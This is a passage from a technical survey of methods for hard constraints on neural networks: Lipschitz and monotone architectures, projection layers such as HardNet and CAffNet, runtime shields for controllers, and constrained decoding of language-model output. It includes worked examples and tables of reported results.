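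The GroupSort activation solves this problem by sorting the numbers in each small group into descending order, which rearranges them without discarding any. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of (1, −1)/√2 then return exactly |x|. Anil and co-authors proved that networks of this kind can approximate every scalar-valued Lipschitz function. In their proof, the distance between inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, and the result does not automatically carry over to Euclidean distance.

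ReLU also works if a layer adds its input to its output. For example, the layer x + 2 ReLU(−x) computes |x|, and its slope is always 1 or −1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved that 1-Lipschitz networks with such connections can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. Brau and colleagues know of no corresponding result for several outputs.

Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can still represent any decision boundary in classification. For two classes, the score can be the distance from an input x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by r changes this score by at most r, so the score is 1-Lipschitz. This score also gives the best possible certificate, because the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

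This function is 1 − |x| for the three points at −2, 0 and 2, where interval bounds fail, and its Lipschitz certificates cover every radius below 1.

The constraint excludes standard attention, the operation that lets a Transformer combine information from different parts of its input. Take three tokens, each represented by a single number, with values t, a and −a. In the simplest version of attention, the output for the first token is an average of the three values, weighted in proportion to e^(t²), e^(ta) and e^(−ta). At t = 0, the slope of this output with respect to t is (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. The slope grows without limit as a increases, so no single L bounds it for every a. Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite, but it can still be very large.

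Some researchers replace the dot products in attention with negative squared distances, which gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows design ideas from Transformers but leaves out attention.

### What training loses

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained Lipschitz networks with different values of L on CIFAR-10.

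| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 36/255 | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Unconstrained | 93.0% | – | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.0% | – | 61.9% |

Limited expressivity cannot explain the poor results for L = 1. Dividing the scores of the L = 4 network by 4 gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and certificates. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore reach 78.2% standard and 62.1% certified accuracy, but training with L = 1 produced one that was worse on both measures.

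The training loss explains much of the difference. With two classes, a margin of 0.6 corresponds to a predicted probability of only 65%, so training still favors a wider margin even though the answer is already correct. If the scores are 16 times as large, the margin is 9.6 and the probability is above 99.99%. Training then concentrates on the images the network still misclassifies, which raises standard accuracy but leaves smaller certified radii. Béthune and colleagues identified this effect of the scaling factor. Chiron and colleagues set the scale automatically by adjusting L until the network's confidence matches its accuracy, which gives L ≈ 35 on CIFAR-10.

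The last two columns also show how conservative the certificates can be. The L = 128 network has almost no certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), yet it classified 32.8% of images correctly under attacks at radius 0.5. Adversarial training gave the highest accuracy under those attacks but provides no formal guarantee.

Too little data is another cause of lost accuracy. Without synthetic images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised standard accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. With synthetic images, increasing it from 256 to 512 million parameters raised both. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. This gain also suggests that these architectures have not reached the limit of what they can represent.

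### Monotone architectures

The simplest monotone architecture uses non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations. If x ≤ x′ in every coordinate, then multiplying both by non-negative weights, adding the same bias and applying the activation all preserve this order, so every layer does too. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof and keeps each weight non-negative by squaring an unrestricted trainable parameter. The output usually needs to be monotone in only some inputs, such as income in a loan decision. The other inputs can first pass through an ordinary network, because only the paths from the monotone inputs need non-negative weights.

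With ReLU, this architecture can compute only convex functions and misses N by at least 1/4. Other designs guarantee monotonicity and can still compute N exactly:

| Architecture | What guarantees monotonicity | N(x) on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed activations | Non-negative weights, with both ReLU(z) and its reflection −ReLU(−z) | 1 + [−ReLU(−x)] |
| Non-positive weights | An even number of layers, so the reversals cancel | 1 − ReLU(−x) |
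| Min-max network | Minima and maxima of linear functions with non-negative slopes | min{x + 1, 1} |
| Lattice | Values on a grid that never fall, with interpolation between them | 0, 1 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1 |
| Lipschitz network plus a ramp | Adding Lx to an L-Lipschitz function | x/2 + (1 − \|x\|/2) |

The last row connects the two kinds of architecture. If a function never falls by more than L per unit of input, adding Lx makes it monotone. The function 1 − |x|/2 has slopes of 1/2 and −1/2, so adding x/2 is enough.

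*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* proves that four layers with non-negative weights can match any monotone function at any finite set of points, provided the activations alternate between ReLU and its reflection. The first layer places a boundary between each pair of points with different targets. The next two layers combine these boundaries into one neuron per point, which switches on for exactly those points whose targets are at least as high as its own point's target. With the points ordered by target, the last layer adds up the increases from one target to the next to produce the correct value at each point. For 1,000 points, the first layer of this construction can need about 500,000 neurons, so the theorem doesn't indicate how large a network needs to be in practice.

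A network with non-positive weights can do the same, because two negative layers with ReLU between them act like two positive layers with the reflected activation. It can be hard to train. If the biases start at zero and the inputs are positive, every neuron in the first layer receives a negative number and outputs 0, so the weights get no gradient. The paper therefore proposes a layer with unrestricted weights that computes

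W⁺ReLU(x) + W⁻ReLU(−x) + b,

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. Both terms rise with x. The sign of a weight now decides which way the function bends, and ordinary gradient descent can choose it. The second matrix multiplication caused no measurable slowdown in the paper's tests.

The size of a lattice grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with two values per input has 2^d corners for d inputs, which is 8,192 for 13 inputs and about 268 million for 28, so practical versions combine many small lattices.

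Newer designs are meant to be more flexible or transparent. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) extends the min-max idea. Each branch takes the maximum of several linear functions with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotone network with one input. The output is the minimum of these branches and the largest input, and the paper proves that such networks can approximate every monotone function.

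*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) replaces each weight with a smooth curve, so that people can inspect how one neuron affects another. Such a curve rises if its coefficients increase from one to the next. The network stores the first coefficient and computes each later one by adding the exponential of an unrestricted number to the previous coefficient. Exponentials are always positive, so the curve rises whatever values training produces.

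They also consider networks that turn inputs into features for another program to compare, and prove that if an ordinary network separates a dataset into ball-shaped groups using n features, some monotone network separates it into the same groups using at most 2n. For example, the tent function T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises and then falls, but it is the difference between two functions that never fall. A monotone network can output these two functions as separate features without losing information. Recovering T from them requires subtraction, which is not monotone, so a network with a monotone final output still cannot compute T. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the features.

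### Three methods on one constraint

Penalties, verification and architecture can all address monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), by Liu and co-authors, combines penalties with verification. It trains a network with few restrictions on its weights, penalises decreases in the output as the monotonic inputs increase, and then uses mixed-integer programming to search the whole input range for a violation.

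With one hidden layer, the slope at any input is the sum of the active neurons' contributions. In N, the first neuron contributes 1 and the second −1. The slope would be −1 if only the second were active, but the program's constraints rule this out because the second neuron is never active without the first. The smallest possible slope is therefore 0, and N passes even though it has a negative weight, which a non-negative architecture would forbid. For N + S, the program returns a slope of −10,000 on the falling side of the spike.

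*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* collects results for these methods on standard datasets, as do Krasnov and colleagues. The table gives accuracy for predicting reoffending (the COMPAS dataset), loan defaults and heart disease. The prediction must be monotone in 4 of 13 inputs for reoffending, 5 of 28 for loan defaults and 2 of 13 for heart disease.

| Method | Reoffending | Loan defaults | Heart disease |
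|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, then verification | 68.8% | 65.2% | – |
| Repeated verification and repair (COMET) | – | – | 86% |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid activations | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% |
| Lattices | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% |
| Smooth min-max network | 69.5% | 65.4% | 88.5% |
| Lipschitz monotone network | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% |
| Unrestricted weights, activation chosen by sign | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% |
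| Monotone curves | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% |

The newest architectures match or slightly beat the verified networks on the first two datasets, and their guarantee needs no separate proof. The gap is wider on chest X-rays, where, with features from a pretrained network, the verified method reached 62.3%, the smooth min-max network 67.9% and monotone curves 67.7%. Min-max networks improved greatly when smooth versions replaced the hard minima and maxima, which suggests that their earlier weakness came from training.

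None of these comparisons includes an unconstrained neural network, so they do not show how much enforcing monotonicity reduces accuracy. Krasnov and colleagues include one in a test on artificial monotone functions of six variables, where the monotone network had a mean squared error of 0.05 and the unconstrained one 16,063. The targets lie between 0 and 1, so even a constant guess would have an error below 1. The unconstrained network evidently failed to train properly, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of monotonicity.

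The table also leaves out networks that rely only on a training penalty to enforce the constraint. In Wiedemann and colleagues' test, these networks fitted the data less well than a monotone architecture and usually still violated the constraint.

Verification still takes the most computation of the three methods. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* reports that integer programming and SMT solvers can take prohibitively long, and each retrained network needs a new proof. Constrained architectures avoid this work, but each kind of data needs its own design. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that academic work on monotone networks has dealt with fixed lists of inputs, while lenders also use payment histories that grow over time. Recurrent networks process such histories step by step, and a patent assigned to a credit bureau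 already covers versions whose weights are restricted to keep the networks monotone.

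## Correcting outputs with projection layers and runtime shields

Lipschitz and monotone architectures restrict what happens inside the network. A correction step can enforce constraints on single outputs, such as a limit on a command, without these restrictions by repairing each output before use. A projection layer, placed at the end of the network, moves the raw output to the nearest permitted output, or to another permitted output that is easier to compute. Engineers usually train the network with this layer attached. A runtime shield is a separate program that checks a finished controller's commands and replaces dangerous ones with commands from a backup controller.

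### Correcting one constraint

Suppose the raw output is f, a list of numbers, and the constraint is a·f ≤ b, where a lists the coefficients. If f satisfies the constraint, the nearest permitted output is f itself. Otherwise the nearest one lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there is along a, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Moving from f to f − ta reaches the boundary when

a·f − t‖a‖² = b, so t = (a·f − b)/‖a‖².

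A ReLU combines the two cases in one formula:

P(f) = f − a ReLU(a·f − b)/‖a‖².

Both a and b can depend on the input x. In an example from Min and Azizan, a network's two outputs must satisfy y₀ ≥ x·y₁, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. If the raw output at x = 1 is (3, 5), then a·f = −3 + 5 = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts a once, giving (3, 5) − (−1, 1) = (4, 4). For the car that has to brake at v²/(2d) or harder, the formula reduces to the larger of the network's output and that limit.

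### Several constraints at once

Enforcing constraints one at a time can fail, because correcting the output to satisfy one may violate another. Suppose the constraints are y₀ ≥ 0 and y₀ + y₁ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (0.5, 3). Projecting onto the second constraint gives (−0.75, 1.75), which violates the first. Finding the nearest output that satisfies several constraints generally requires an optimisation solver, which would have to run for every input at every training step.

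HardNet, the method of Min and Azizan, avoids the solver by making a different correction. It writes the constraints as l ≤ Af ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and computes

P(f) = f + A⁺[ReLU(l − Af) − ReLU(Af − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying P(f) by A gives Af with every entry clipped to its limits. All the constraints therefore hold, and any entry already within its limits keeps its value. In the example, y₀ stays at 0.5 and y₁ falls from 3 to 0.5.

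The formula works only if A has full row rank, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others. A can therefore have at most as many rows as the network has outputs, though each row can have both a lower and an upper limit.

Every input must also have at least one permitted output, and the formula still returns a value, without any warning, when there is none. If a car needs to brake at 10 m/s² or more but its brakes cannot exceed 8 m/s², the formula changes a raw output of 5 to 10 and a raw output of 12 to 8.

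HardNet can also move the output farther than necessary. The nearest permitted output to the raw output (0.5, 3) is (0, 1), which is 2.06 away, but HardNet moves the raw output by 2.5. The difference can be much larger when two constraints are nearly parallel, such as y₁ ≤ 1 and 0.01y₀ + y₁ ≤ 1. The raw output (20, 0.9) violates the second constraint by 0.1. Lowering y₁ by 0.1 would satisfy both constraints, but HardNet keeps y₁ fixed and lowers y₀ from 20 to 10.

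### Why the network can still approximate every permitted target

Let g be a target that satisfies the constraints, and let f be a network close to it. Since Ag is within the limits, Af can exceed them by no more than the difference between Af and Ag. The correction is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the network's error, which leads to

‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) ‖g − f‖,

where the matrix norms are spectral norms. If A varies continuously with the input over a closed and bounded set, the factor in brackets never exceeds some number K. To get within ε of the target after correction, the network only has to get within ε/K before it, and the ordinary universal approximation theorem says that some network does.

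For the nearly parallel constraints above, K is about 400, so the theorem allows the correction to magnify errors considerably. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set is safer because it never increases the error. The raw output, the corrected output and the target form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the corrected output, so the side from the raw output to the target is the longest.

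Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a function of one variable, with different limits on the output in different parts of [−2, 2]. With 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2, HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16 over the whole interval, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty. The limits kept HardNet's outputs reasonable where there were no data. With training points across the whole interval, the errors were 0.06 for HardNet and 0.04 for the ordinary network.

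### When constraints outnumber outputs

A robot that takes two commands and has to avoid three obstacles has too many constraints for HardNet. Zhao and colleagues' CAffNet accepts any number of affine inequalities. For each combination of constraints, it computes an output that meets them all with equality. It then discards the candidates that violate any other constraint and keeps the remaining one nearest to the raw output. At least one candidate always remains. For example, if the permitted set has corners, each corner is a candidate because it is the only point where some group of constraints holds with equality, and it violates no other constraint. When a group leaves some freedom, such as the position along an edge, a second network learns where to place the output.

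A set of m constraints can form up to 2ᵐ − 1 groups. Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 11 constraints and 1,023 groups of up to five. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, compared with 0.002 seconds for HardNet and 26 seconds for IPOPT, a conventional solver. CAffNet satisfied every constraint, and its average objective was within 2% of IPOPT's. HardNet's rank condition did not hold for these problems, and it violated nearly every equality, by up to about 0.014. A reduced version of CAffNet, which tries only single constraints and groups of five, took 0.7 seconds and gave the same objective.

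CAffNet's output can jump when a small change in the input makes a different candidate the nearest. If the network is a controller, its command then changes suddenly.

### Approaching the permitted set in steps

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, handle convex sets in general, including balls and cones. They split the permitted set into two simpler sets, typically one for the equalities and one for the limits, and alternate between them in a way that converges to the nearest point in both. Suppose two outputs must add up to 1 and neither may be negative, and the raw output is (1, 3). With one choice of settings, the successive results are

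(−0.5, 1.5), (−0.25, 1.25), (−0.125, 1.125), …

The results approach (0, 1), the nearest permitted output. Each one satisfies the equality exactly, while the violation of y₀ ≥ 0 halves at each step and is about 0.001 after ten. The program must stop after a finite number of steps, so it satisfies the inequalities only approximately. An engineer can measure the remaining violation before using the output, and can tighten the limits slightly to allow for it.

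For nonlinear equality constraints, *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) builds a linear approximation of the constraint at the current output, projects the output onto it, and repeats until the error is below a chosen tolerance. Suppose two outputs represent a direction and must satisfy y₀² + y₁² = 1. The raw output (1.5, 0) moves to (1.083, 0), then (1.003, 0), then (1.000005, 0). However, the method cannot take a step from (0, 0), because the constraint's gradient is zero there.

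The guarantee that correction never increases the error also fails for curved sets. If the target on the unit circle is (1, 0), the raw output (−0.1, 0) has an error of 1.1, but correcting it to the nearest permitted output, (−1, 0), raises the error to 2. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann therefore apply the correction during training only when it lowers the loss.

In a test of ENFORCE, a nonlinear equation linked one input and two outputs. An ordinary network violated the equation by up to 17% of the largest value in the data, and a network trained with a penalty by up to 8%. ENFORCE kept every violation below 0.0001%. It also reduced the average percentage error of the predictions from 0.34% to 0.06%, and added 6 milliseconds per 1,000 predictions. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of constraints, and it does not handle inequality constraints.

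DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) accepts nonlinear equalities and inequalities. The network predicts some of the outputs, and DC3 solves the equalities for the rest. DC3 then takes gradient steps to reduce any violations of the inequalities, and the remaining violation depends on the number and size of these steps. Min and Azizan note that a fixed division into predicted and solved outputs can fail. For example, x·y₀ + (x − 1)·y₁ = 1 determines y₁ at x = 0 and y₀ at x = 1, so the network cannot freely predict either output for every input.

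Which valid output is nearest depends on how the engineer measures distance. Suppose forecasts for two regions are 60 and 50 but must add up to 100. Ordinary distance takes 5 from each. If their variances are 9 and 1, weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance takes 9 from the first and 1 from the second. In *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025) put weighted projections into networks that predict whole probability distributions. A formula gives the corrected mean and spread for linear equalities, but not for nonlinear ones.

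### Gradients lost at the boundary

Projection can stall training. Under the constraint y₀ ≥ y₁, the raw outputs (3, 5), (2, 6) and (0, 8) all project to (4, 4). Suppose the raw output is (3, 5) and the target is (5, 3), which satisfies the constraint. Moving the raw output slightly towards the target leaves the corrected output at (4, 4), and moving it parallel to the boundary increases the error. The gradient is therefore zero, and training stops with a squared error of 2.

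Other training examples usually end the stall. Min and Azizan reproduced it with a single example, and it disappeared when they added a second or took steps ten times as large. They also suggest first training without the layer, using a penalty to bring the raw outputs close to the permitted set.

RAYEN, a 2023 method by Tordesillas, How and Hutter, uses a point that the engineer chooses inside the permitted set. If the raw output is outside the set, RAYEN moves it straight towards that point and stops at the boundary. This is exact and fast for convex sets, but the set has to be the same for every input because the preparation takes too long to repeat. All raw outputs beyond the boundary on the same ray from the chosen point become the same point, so the gradient along the ray is zero there.

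Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, shrink each ray smoothly instead, so that different raw outputs always give different results. For the interval [−1, 1] with inner point 0, one version clips the raw output u to the interval and multiplies the result by

0.1 + 0.9u²/(u² + 1).

This turns 3 into 0.91 and 10 into about 0.99, where clipping alone would return 1 for both. Beyond the boundary, the gradient never reaches zero but becomes very small, falling from 0.054 at u = 3 to 0.002 at u = 10. The output can approach the limit but never reach it. The layer also changes permitted raw outputs, turning 1 into 0.55, so it is unsuitable for correcting an already trained network.

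Schneider and Kuhn compared the methods on dividing money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. They scored each method by its returns relative to their variability, where higher is better. Soft-radial projection scored 0.70, RAYEN 0.60, HardNet 0.46 and nearest-point projection 0.44. The scores varied considerably between runs, especially HardNet's. On a second task, sending taxis to 150 zones, soft-radial projection, RAYEN, HardNet and DC3 all served 84% of demand, while nearest-point projection served 72%. Lost gradients can evidently reduce performance, but how much depends on the task.

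### Comparing the methods

| Method | Constraints accepted | Can they vary with the input? | How closely outputs satisfy them | Work per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Affine, with independent rows and no more rows than outputs | Yes | Exactly | One formula |
| CAffNet | Any number of affine inequalities | Yes | Exactly | Up to 2ᵐ − 1 formulas for m constraints |
| Πnet | Convex | Yes | Equalities exactly, inequalities increasingly closely | Repeated simple projections |
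| DC3 | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | Yes | Increasingly closely, with no general guarantee | Solving equations, then gradient steps |
| ENFORCE | Smooth nonlinear equalities | Yes | To a chosen tolerance, if the steps converge | Repeated tangent projections |
| RAYEN | Convex | No | Exactly | One formula, after preparation |
| Soft-radial projection | Convex | Yes, with extra work | Exactly, and strictly inside | One formula for flat-sided sets and balls, otherwise a search along a line |

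"Exactly" ignores rounding, which matters most for HardNet, CAffNet and RAYEN because they often place the output right on a limit.

Min and Azizan tested some of these methods as fast substitutes for an optimisation solver. Each problem asks for 100 numbers y that minimise

½yᵀQy + pᵀsin(y), subject to Ay ≤ b and Cy = x,

with 50 inequalities and 50 equalities, which is the most that HardNet can accept for 100 outputs. Only x changes from problem to problem. The networks trained on 10,000 random values of x with the objective itself as the loss, so nobody had to solve any problems in advance.

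| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Largest inequality violation | Largest equality violation | Time on the test problems | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT solver | −14.28 | 0 | 0 | 1,182 ms | – |
| Ordinary network | −27.43 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms | 1.3 minutes |
| Penalty | −13.13 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms | 1.3 minutes |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 ms | 60 minutes |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 ms | 22 minutes |

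The ordinary network achieved a better objective value than the solver only because it ignored the constraints. The penalty removed the inequality violations, but the network still violated all 50 equality constraints. HardNet satisfied every constraint and came within 1.3% of the solver's objective, compared with 12% for DC3. It was also about 177 times as fast as the solver. However, training it took as long as running the solver on the whole test set about 1,100 times, so it saves time only when there are many similar problems to solve.

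Grontas and colleagues ran the same kind of tests with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. Πnet solved the vast majority of problems to within 5% of the solver's objective, with violations of at most 0.001. At the largest size, DC3's training diverged with its default settings, and even after tuning, DC3 left violations too large for practical use. Replacing Πnet's projection with a general-purpose GPU solver increased the training time to about 14 hours.

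### What correction cannot secure

A projection layer needs the correct permitted set every time the network runs. If a car's sensor reports an obstacle at twice its real distance, the layer enforces only half the braking that the car needs. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not cover hazards missing from the constraints or errors in the model on which those constraints are based.

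These layers also correct each output separately, so they cannot by themselves guarantee properties that relate outputs at different inputs. For example, subtracting the narrow spike S from the earlier network N gives a network whose output never exceeds 1, so a layer that enforces this limit leaves it unchanged. Yet the output falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1 as x goes from 0.5 to 0.5002, which violates monotonicity and any reasonable limit on sensitivity.

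### How a runtime shield works

A shield needs only a controller's inputs and outputs, so an engineer can add one to a commercial product without seeing the controller's weights. In the tank example, the safe commands at level h run from 3 − h to 9 − h. A shield replaces any network command outside this range with 6 − h, which brings the level to 5.

The difficult part is usually working out which states the backup can handle. Suppose a cart's position p and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, and the backup stops the cart in one step, during which the cart travels v/2. At p = 1 and v = 1, the cart is within its limits, but braking takes it to p = 1.5. The backup therefore works only from states where p + v/2 is also between −1 and 1. Later steps add no further conditions because the cart has stopped. The shield has to intervene before the cart leaves this smaller set of states.

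Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, automate this for backups whose commands are weighted sums of the state variables:

1. They nudge each state variable and command slightly, record the effect, and fit a linear model of the system.
2. A standard method from control theory chooses the backup's initial weights.
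3. Linear programs find how far the system could overshoot each limit after one step, two steps and so on. This adds conditions until no later step can break a limit.
4. If the resulting set omits any starting state, the program adjusts the weights and repeats the calculation.

One test system is a pendulum that must balance upright. It starts within 20° of vertical, turning at no more than 20° per second, and must stay below 30° and 30° per second. The initial backup controller failed from one corner of this starting region, but a few rounds of adjustment produced one that worked from every starting state in the region.

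The finished shield replaces the network's command c with the backup's command K if the two differ by more than a threshold λ, which is about 0.22 for the pendulum. A search based on trial runs sets λ to avoid violations while minimizing unnecessary interventions.

### How well the shields worked

Shi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of eight simulated systems. Without a shield, the neural controllers violated their safety limits in an average of 79 trials per system, ranging from 7 for a line of four cars to 182 for a quadcopter. With the shield, there were no violations.

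An earlier kind of shield also prevented every violation. It uses a model to predict the next state and checks that state with a polynomial. This degree-four polynomial has 15 terms with two state variables, and would have 330 with the car platoon's seven. The earlier shields took 2.2 times as much computing time and 3.9 times as much memory as the new ones. They also intervened 1.5 times as often on average, so the new shields are more permissive in practice.

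Permissiveness matters because a shield that always used the backup could be perfectly safe but would make the network pointless. The rule Shi and colleagues use also limits the network, though less severely, because every command that reaches the machine is within λ of a linear policy. If a good controller differs from that policy by more than λ, the shielded network cannot reproduce it, even where its commands would be safe. Projection layers such as HardNet do not have this limitation.

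The proof covers the backup acting alone, not the mixture of network and backup commands. Suppose the backup multiplies a deviation by 0.9 at each step, so a deviation that starts below the limit of 1 stays below it. If the network may add up to 0.22 per step, the deviation can grow towards 2.2. The network might also steer the system to a state that the backup cannot handle. Trial runs cannot exclude such problems, because by the 3/n rule, 1,000 fresh trials without a violation only bound the violation rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

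The proof also assumes that the linear model is accurate. For example, a car's sideways speed is proportional to the sine of its heading angle, and a linear model fitted at 0° overstates that speed by 5% at 30° and by 57% at 90°. Two of the eight systems were cars that could turn by up to 90°. An engineer could address both problems by treating the model error and the network's deviation from the backup as disturbances when computing the safe set, much as allowing for a range of drainage rates makes the tank's constraint stricter. That would leave a smaller safe set and require more interventions.

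### Training with the correction in place

A shield based on a control barrier function can make small adjustments to commands instead of switching to a backup. The barrier function h depends on the state and is zero or positive only at safe states. Each command must keep the rate of change of h at or above −αh, for some positive α. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For many machines this condition is affine in the command, so either a solver or a projection layer can enforce it. The guarantee depends on adjusting the command continuously, so a computer that updates it at intervals needs some margin.

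Min and Azizan compared the two approaches on a simulated wheeled robot with two obstacles, using a score that combines distance from the goal with control effort (lower is better). A solver that made the smallest safe change to each command of a hand-designed controller prevented all violations, with an average score of 948. HardNet trained a network with the correction attached and also had no violations, but it scored 519 and computed the test commands in 2.7 milliseconds instead of 579. An unconstrained network scored 422 by violating the safety condition.

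The solver's cost was higher partly because it could only stay close to a controller whose design did not account for obstacles. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added CAffNet's correction to a network trained without it. The robot got stuck near an obstacle, short of its goal. When the network was trained with the correction, the robot got close to the goal without a collision.

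## Enforcing constraints on language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program called the decoder picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special end token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

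For a language model, the input x is the prompt, and the permitted set C(x) contains texts instead of numbers, such as all the queries a database can execute. Constrained decoding is the counterpart of a projection layer, but it corrects each token as the decoder picks it, without access to the finished output.

### Removing tokens that cannot lead to valid text

Suppose the output must be a price, written as one or more digits, a point and exactly two more digits. An automaton, a simple program with a fixed set of states, can track which part of the price comes next. Only digits can follow "12.", so if the model gives probability 0.3 to "5", 0.2 to "50" and 0.5 to a dash, the decoder removes the dash and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. If it then picks "5", it must remove "50" at the next step, because "12.550" has three decimals.

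This removal of tokens is called masking. Software often needs output in JSON, a format that stores data in named fields. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how the tool Outlines turns a list of required fields into an automaton. An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot match brackets nested to any depth. For programming languages, the decoder therefore uses a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. This works with any model whose token probabilities the decoder can access.

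The main practical difficulty is that tokens rarely match the units of the grammar. A single token can end one word of a programming language and begin the next. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), earlier tools took more than a second per token or needed over 30 minutes of preparation for each grammar. The paper's tool takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token, which adds 2.5 to 16 seconds to a 500-token answer.

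If the mask removes exactly the tokens that cannot lead to a valid text, the finished text is always valid, whatever the model's weights. The guarantee applies only if generation finishes, so a decoder that reaches its length limit halfway through a JSON field leaves invalid JSON.

### Valid form and harmful content

The guarantee also covers only what the grammar describes. A grammar can require a payment instruction to name an existing account, but it cannot ensure that the account is the one the user meant. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a word problem about the price of hiring a vehicle when some hours are free. With masking, the model produced a well-formed formula that gave the wrong price.

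A rule such as "do no harm" has no agreed formula, so developers enforce it through training and through filters, which are learned classifiers that check prompts or outputs. Both methods underenforce the rule. Evaluators measure how often a system produces prohibited content on a set of test requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, but both rates apply only to requests like those in the test. A mask can guarantee that listed words never appear, but no list of words defines harm. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment with such a mask on film reviews.

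### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask checks whether a valid ending is possible, but not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose a text starts with A or B, and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The model then reaches a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Probability of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid texts | Share with masking |
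|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

If an engineer generates texts without a mask and discards the invalid ones, 9% of the remaining texts start with A, compared with 90% when a mask is used. The mask doesn't change the probabilities of the first token, because both tokens can lead to a valid text. But once the decoder has picked A, the mask only allows an ending to which the model assigns a very low probability.

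Park, Wang and colleagues observed this in Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time without constraints. They then added a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The decoder picked 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the only valid string is 00000.

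Nguyen and colleagues prove a result that may seem to contradict this: for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of a valid correct answer. If Z_t is the share of probability that the mask leaves at step t along a valid text y, then

P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z_t exceeds 1, so masking never lowers the probability of y. In the example, suppose each first token has a single valid ending. Masking raises the probability of the text starting with B from 0.09 to 0.1, and that of the text starting with A from 0.009 to 0.9. This uneven increase causes the distortion. If the text starting with B is the correct answer, masking produces it 10% of the time, compared with 9% for one attempt without a mask and 91% for retrying until the text is valid. Retrying takes about ten attempts on average here, and far more for a long text with a strict grammar.

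### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

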